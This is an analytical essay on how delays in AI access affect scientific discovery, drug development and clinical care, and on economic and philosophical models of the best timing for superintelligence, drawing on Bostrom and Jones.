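About half of OpenAI's respondents expected AI to bring some discoveries forward by three to six years. Even if they are right, that gain would come from having AI for many years. A laboratory that gets one model three months late can lose at most three months on work it could have done with that model.

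Saving scientists time at their desks may not lead to earlier results. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

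If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a month, having 40 ideas instead of 12 doesn't let it test more. It gains only if AI helps it choose which to test. If better choices raised the share of tested ideas that are correct from one in ten to two in ten, the laboratory would make twice as many discoveries with the same staff and equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing ideas by plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. By that rule, the laboratory could run a dull simulation first if it would settle whether a long series of later experiments is worth doing.

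### A discovery in 21 hours?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost ten years to match the agents' combined hours. That would make S very large for this step.

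However, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

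The dispute affects estimates of how much the agents sped up research, as well as who gets credit. If people told the agents where to look, the 21 hours don't include the time those people had spent learning what to look for. If another team already had the same result, the search brought the discovery forward only by however long that team would have taken to publish. By early October, no one had established what the enzymes do, which usually takes laboratory experiments.

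### Why medicines arrive slowly

Developing a new drug takes billions of dollars and more than a decade (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). The table gives the typical length of each stage, which varies widely between diseases.

| Stage | Typical length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, designing a molecule, testing it in cells and animals | 3–6 years | growing cells, making compounds, watching animals for harm |
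| Phase 1 trial | several months to a year | raising doses cautiously in a small group |
| Phase 2 trial | several months to 2 years | looking for benefit in up to a few hundred patients |
| Phase 3 trial | 1–4 years | enrolling and following hundreds or thousands of patients |
| Regulatory review | 6–10 months in the US, once the regulator accepts the application | checking the evidence and the factory |

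Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published. The United States authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Even that was exceptionally fast, because governments paid for manufacturing in advance, the trial stages overlapped, and the virus was so common that the trials soon showed a clear difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

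Enrolment and follow-up determine how long an ordinary trial takes. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients, enrols 50 a month and follows each for a year. Enrolment takes 20 months, and the last patient finishes a year later, at month 32. A model that analyses the data in an hour instead of a month saves time only after that point.

How long late access delays a drug therefore depends on the stage the drug has reached. If AI could do half the design work ten times as fast, a 13-week wait during the design stage would delay the drug by about six weeks. The same wait in the middle of the follow-up year would not delay it, because the team would have no use for the model yet.

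### Could AI shorten the slow stages?

AI could shorten trials as well as speed up design. A system that found eligible patients in hospital records and doubled the enrolment rate would shorten the trial above from 32 months to 22. Choosing better drugs would also help, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with 1.5 times the effect would need about 444 patients instead of 1,000, and the trial would take 21 months. Neither change shortens the follow-up. That would require an early sign that reliably predicts the later outcome, such as a blood test that regulators accept in place of survival.

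Most drugs fail in trials, so AI could also help by raising the success rate. If two candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no trial ran faster. Late access would then do harm that the formula leaves out, because companies still waiting for AI would pick worse candidates than they would have with it.

The best current evidence that AI can produce better drug candidates concerns the first step of design. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so designers have to find a molecule that binds tightly to it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed binders for 12 such proteins and that two outside organisations tested them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory that wants ten working binders needs to test about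 20 designs instead of 67 to 100. Laboratories can test many designs at once, so the higher success rate saves more money than time. A molecule that binds well can still be toxic or block a protein that turns out not to matter for the disease.

Mythos 5.1 also rewrote parts of seven programs that biologists use to analyse DNA and proteins, making them 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. Such work would normally take specialist engineers weeks, and Anthropic points out that academic laboratories often can't afford it. Cheaper coding can therefore help biology even if AI does none of the laboratory work.

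Industry leaders see the most benefit from AI in paperwork. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 of them by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, 54% said AI was delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% in research analysis and 1% in the wet lab, where people do physical experiments, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. The drug company Novo Nordisk claims that AI cut the time to produce clinical documentation from ten weeks to ten minutes, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration*. Even if all other work on a drug had stopped until that document was finished, saving ten weeks would shorten a 12-year development process by less than 2%. The real saving is probably smaller, because people at pharmaceutical companies review such drafts before sending them to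 a regulator.

Robots could speed up the laboratory stage by working at night and running more experiments at once, though they can't make cells or animals grow faster. Anthropic has built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area and published a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment, spot errors and write scripts to coordinate several machines. But Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, told Reuters that this kind of automation is in its "very early innings" and that real laboratory work will remain the final test for a while, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

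### What biologists could use in 2026

Life scientists waited longer than programmers for the strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model instead. Researchers soon complained, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The table shows how the rules changed.

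| 2026 | What life-science users could do |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Use Fable 5, but with nearly all biology questions going to an Opus model |
| August 7 | Use Fable 5 for most everyday health, teaching and clinical questions |
| Late August | Use a Mythos-class model, for the first few vetted researchers |
| Early September | Use Mythos 5.1, for vetted US organisations |
| November | Apply for Mythos 5.2 |

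With the August change, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to another model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Some researchers with rare disease grants could ask for exemptions, according to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*.

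Approved biologists get Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The programme loosens only the limits on professional life-science work. At first it was open only to US organisations, so researchers elsewhere had to wait longer.

A biologist outside the programme could therefore have waited up to five months, from June to November, just to apply to use a Mythos-class model. How much this delay mattered depends on how much worse the Opus models were. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The scores may be close partly because Opus 5 did the biology tasks in both cases. Opus users fell well behind in September, when Fable 5.1 reached 52.6%. But by November Opus 5.5 had scored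 58.7%, which suggests that they waited about two months at most for the same ability.

If the better model would have done 30% of a laboratory's work twice as fast as Opus did, nine weeks without it delayed the laboratory by a little over one week. Laboratories that design proteins all day may have lost more time. But on Anthropic's test of binder design, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, so for this work, permission to use a model without safeguards may matter more than which model a scientist uses.

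### The case for the safeguards

Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Requests for that kind of help are hard to tell from legitimate ones because medical research also involves pathogens and toxins. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

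Anthropic uses classifiers, small AI systems that detect whether a question falls within a protected area, to catch dangerous requests. A broad classifier is harder to evade than a narrow one but blocks many harmless questions. Anthropic started with a broad one because refining it first would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by "weeks or months". The restriction let programmers have the model sooner without making biologists wait longer than they would have under that delay.

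Critics dispute the danger. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. It warns that such claims invite heavy regulation, which could delay new therapies for decades. Outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's evidence on trust, and some were sceptical in September when it said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used towards biological weapons. But a lasting ban on AI in biology would set research back far more than the 2026 restrictions, which Anthropic loosened within months.

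A delay of a week or two in legitimate research is worth accepting if it really reduces the chance of a man-made epidemic. It is less certain that the safeguards do this, because attackers may find a way around them or wait for an open-weight model. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and suggests combining limits on access with screening of the materials a weapon would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence. In November, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on new medicines and protection against misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

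### When the tool already works

If a hospital could use a tool today, each week of delay means losing a full week of its benefits. If a screening program would prevent ten cases of blindness a week, introducing it 13 weeks late leads to 130 more cases. Now suppose a drug would prevent ten cases a week once approved, and its designers get a better model 13 weeks late. If that postpones the drug by about six weeks, as assumed earlier, the delay leads to about 59 more cases, provided the drug succeeds. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected number of additional cases is about six.

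The limits on Fable 5 caused some of this kind of direct delay. For two months, a doctor who wanted its help with a patient's test results often got an answer from an Opus model instead. The harm depends on how often the weaker model gave a worse answer that the doctor acted on, and nobody seems to have measured that.

For most clinical AI, access to the newest model has not been the main obstacle. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of four years of US insurance claims. Regulators had cleared more than 500 AI devices, but only two, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 paid claims each. A hospital may have to pay for a tool out of a small computing budget, connect it to its records and retrain its staff, while insurers pay nothing extra when the tool is used.

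Faster adoption isn't always better. Jain and colleagues cite a finding that almost half of the authorised tools had no clinical validation. A hospital needs evidence that a tool helps patients before it can count those it loses to delay. Jain and colleagues recommend testing tools both before and after hospitals adopt them, and developing shared standards so that each hospital doesn't have to work out its own.

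## Do possible medical gains justify building advanced AI sooner?

Possible medical gains are a reason not to delay much stronger AI for decades, but they are not a good reason to reject a delay of a few years that would make it clearly safer. If only people alive today count, a year's pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a deadly catastrophe by at least about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a pause would lower it that much. People who also care about future generations have reason to accept a longer delay.

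This debate is about whether to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, by years. Such AI might cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing. It might also escape human control and kill everyone, which is what "catastrophe" means below.

### Deaths during a one-year pause

About 60 million people die each year, some 0.7% of those alive. If superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths, each year of delay costs 0.7% of living people their lives. A catastrophe would kill all of them, so lowering its probability by 0.7 percentage points saves the same number of lives on average. More generally, a pause is worthwhile if

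p × f > 0.007 × n

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the pause, f is the fraction of that risk the pause removes and n is its length in years. A ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk fails this test, because it saves 1% of people on average and costs 7%. A five-year pause that halves the risk passes if the risk was above 7% to begin with.

The argument needs several assumptions, and most of them could be wrong.

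| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would end almost all deaths | If it ended a tenth of them, a year's pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.07 points |
| The people it saves would live for centuries | If they gained ten years each and a catastrophe cost everyone 50, the figure would be 0.14 points |
| A catastrophe would kill everyone | If it killed half of humanity, the figure would be 1.4 points |
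| A year's pause delays cures by a year | Research that continues during the pause shortens the delay |
| Only superintelligence could provide the cures | Narrower AI might provide some of them during the pause |
| The pause has no other effects | It could make the eventual launch safer or more dangerous |
| Only people alive today count | Any weight on future generations lowers the figure |

Individuals also differ widely from the average. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45, or about 0.2% a year, while an 85-year-old man has roughly a 10% chance of dying within a year. If each thinks only of himself, a year's pause must cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for the younger man and about 10 for the older one.

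### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, so his later defence of fairly rapid development surprised some readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

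His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

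This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

But people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same percentage each year, at a continuous rate r. People die at a rate of m₀ a year before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest expected life is

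t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

A negative result means launching at once.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year (r is about 0.105), the formula gives a wait of 8.1 months, and the risk at launch is still 18.6%. Another year of safety work after that would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die waiting for a launch that would have saved them. The table gives Bostrom's results for other cases.

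| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

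The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it goes very fast.

However, a serious weakness of the model is its death rate of 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the real one. Bostrom gets that rate by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and the same risk of dying every year. In reality, most people's risk is low now and rises as they age, so far fewer would die during a wait of a few years. With a death rate of 0.7%, the same formula gives a best wait of about 12 years instead of 8.1 months. The rate will rise as today's population ages during the wait, but even at 1% the best wait is almost nine years.

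### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom then assumes that people give less weight to years of life that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life count for about 33 and the 40 they can expect at present count for about 18, so people have less to gain from a successful launch. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 44%.

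A better quality of life after the launch favors a shorter wait, because people would spend each year of waiting at the lower quality. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less as their lives get longer, which makes them more cautious. The table shows how the best wait changes when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
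| Length of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, but extra years count for less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these changes lengthens the wait in the 20% case as much as using a realistic death rate does.

Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them can't wait until the risk is lower.

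### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. They could run it under controlled conditions, look for failures and use it to help with the research. Progress would then slow as they ran out of easy problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, then only to 8.1% over the next five. With 3% discounting, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the developer should build the system quickly, then pause before releasing it widely. He advises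 against fixing the length of the pause in advance. The developer can launch early if tests go well, and should keep working if they keep finding problems.

A pause like this may be hard to arrange. Bostrom thinks the safest kind is one in which the leading developer pauses while it is ahead, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would soon fall behind. Claude Fable 5.2 held its record on the Epoch index for less than two weeks in November 2026. A 1.3-year pause would need a government order or an agreement between the leading companies or countries.

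Such measures could backfire. If a government paused civilian work but exempted the military, development might continue with more secrecy and less attention to safety. A ban in some countries could move the work to others that care less about the danger. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. For these reasons, Bostrom writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

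### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g of 10% a year, and that each year of use carries a probability δ of 1% that everyone dies. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. People should keep using the AI until

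value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g / δ

The left side is the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right side is 10. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the left side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

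How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly they tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its appeal much faster, and people should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction over that time. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, which is below 6, and people should not use the AI at all.

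In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI, and AI may also lengthen people's lives. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for 10% growth.

| γ | AI does not affect the death rate | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Lower mortality makes such a difference because, as Jones puts it, it is "in the same units" as extinction. In this model, extra money matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value. A simplified calculation shows where most of the 29% comes from. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so an expected life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, that rises to 1/0.015, or about 67. If we ignore consumption, the gamble is worth taking when the risk of extinction is below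 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

The result depends on AI halving the death rate, which Jones assumes without estimating how likely it is. AI that only made people richer would justify far less risk.

Jones also compares using AI now with never using it, but notes that waiting for safety research might be better than either. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of a pause to the model. In a corrected version of that calculation from August 2025, a pause is best under some of the assumptions tested.

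### Do future generations favour delay?

People who argue for caution usually count everyone who might live in the future. If humanity could last for a billion years, a ten-year delay would take up one hundred-millionth of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would therefore make up for the delay, even though about 600 million people would die during it.

Opponents of delay object that this argument gives people alive today almost no weight. A parent's death from cancer would count for almost nothing against trillions of possible lives, and few people think about their own families that way. People and governments also seem to care more about the present, since they spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, and many governments leave large debts to later generations.

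Some opponents of delay add that an asteroid could end all complex life, whereas an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilisation. If its members were conscious and had good lives, the future would still contain a great deal of value. Human extinction would then be a disaster mainly for the people alive at the time, who also lose most from a delay. On this view, the usual argument for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which supporters of delay rarely defend.

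The argument exposes a real gap in the case for caution, but it also relies on assumptions. Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious, or whether they would want anything worth having. If the uncertainty is as great as the argument implies, it favours waiting, because humanity could still create AI successors later but could not reverse its own extinction. People may also reasonably care about their children, their culture and other things that an AI civilisation might not preserve.

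Jones's model gives a more surprising result because it includes people not yet born. In his most extreme case, AI makes people infinitely rich at once, γ is 2 and the death rate falls by half. The acceptable risk is then 30%, or 91% if he discounts the future much less. Future people would also live twice as long, so counting them increases the benefit of launching. But this again compares launching now with never launching. If people launch ten years later at a lower risk, later generations still get the longer lives and lose almost nothing from the delay.

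In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think only living people matter. He thinks their interests deserve a place in a more complex view, and that it is useful to work out separately what those interests imply.

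### How much safer would a pause make AI?

For those who count only people alive today, whether to pause AI development depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. Opponents often expect it to achieve very little, since researchers may not be able to solve problems in systems that don't exist yet. Supporters expect a well-timed pause of about five years to cut the risk by at least half, because many more people would work on safety and they would have nearly finished systems to study.

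Under the simple argument, a five-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 3.5% of people now alive. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the pause halves it, the pause saves 10% on average and is clearly worthwhile. If the pause cuts that risk by only a tenth, it saves 2% and isn't worthwhile. No measurement comes close to settling which case is right. Researchers have never been able to observe how often a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, so every estimate of the risk and of how fast it would fall is a judgment.

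### How soon would cures come, and from what?

The hope for rapid cures depends on AI hugely increasing the amount of research. The world has tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers. If AI could do their work and run in hundreds of millions of copies, a cancer cure that would otherwise arrive in 2200 might arrive within years. Someone can accept this and still want to build advanced AI more slowly, because extinction is permanent and a delayed cure would still save later patients.

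More researchers would not remove every obstacle, since trials and laboratory work take time. But even if superintelligence took ten years to deliver its cures, a one-year pause would still delay them by a year, and roughly a year's worth of deaths would follow. Slow cures weaken the case for building AI sooner mainly if they mean that AI would prevent fewer deaths in the end, or that other research would catch up in the meantime.

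Other research might well catch up if a pause covered only the most general systems. AI that designs proteins or helps to choose drug candidates doesn't need to be superintelligent. If such tools could deliver half the reduction in deaths during the pause, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.35% of living people instead of 0.7%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would change his answer. He thinks launching superintelligence 50 years from now might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could matter more than many of the things he models in detail.

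Separating safe medical AI from dangerous general AI could be hard. A system good enough to do a biologist's work might also help someone make a weapon, and the restrictions in place in 2026 blocked many harmless biology questions along with the dangerous ones.

Cures would also have to reach people. Many people still die of treatable diseases because they or their governments can't pay for treatment. If the same happened with treatments against ageing, the simple argument would overstate how many lives an earlier launch would save. Bostrom's claim that the poor have the most to gain from an early launch would also be weaker, because they would share fully in the risk of a catastrophe but might wait decades for the benefits.

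### Who may accept the risk?

A developer that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, a calculation that supports launching at an 18.6% risk leaves out much of what people want.

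Bostrom replies in the online discussion that analysing the options is separate from deciding who should choose between them. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but the surgery comparison can make a gamble with other people's lives look like a personal medical choice.

Consent also complicates the case for delay, because people with terminal illnesses have not agreed to a pause that might take away their only chance of a cure. Many people see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to develop a treatment in time, and for them launching advanced AI needs much stronger consent than pausing it. Someone who counts only deaths sees no such difference. A government that forbids the research falls between killing and failing to develop a treatment, because it stops others from looking for one.

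### Disagreements about facts and about values

People can disagree about a pause because they expect different outcomes or because they care about different things. Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about what would happen.

| Mainly about facts | Mainly about values |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | How much do future people count? |
| How fast would safety research reduce the risk? | Does it matter whether humans or AIs inherit the future? |
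| How many deaths would advanced AI prevent, and when? | Is a distant year of life worth as much as the next one? |
| Could narrower AI provide the same cures? | Should the old, the ill and the poor get priority? |
| Would a pause hold, or move the work elsewhere? | Who has to agree before someone takes the risk? |

In Bostrom's worked example, launching advanced AI immediately carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by 10% a year. If people wait ten years instead of 8.1 months, the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 7%, but the living lose about 9% of their expected years. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who cares only about the living should reject that trade. The best wait becomes about seven years for someone who values humanity's survival beyond the present generation as much as the full 1,400-year lives of everyone now alive, and about 28 years for someone who values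 it ten times as much.

Correcting a factual assumption can matter just as much. With a realistic death rate of 0.7% to 1%, the best wait rises to between nine and 12 years, even for someone who gives future generations no weight. If safety research instead reduced the risk by only 1% a year, that person should launch at once at either death rate, because the first year of waiting would remove only 0.2 percentage points of risk.
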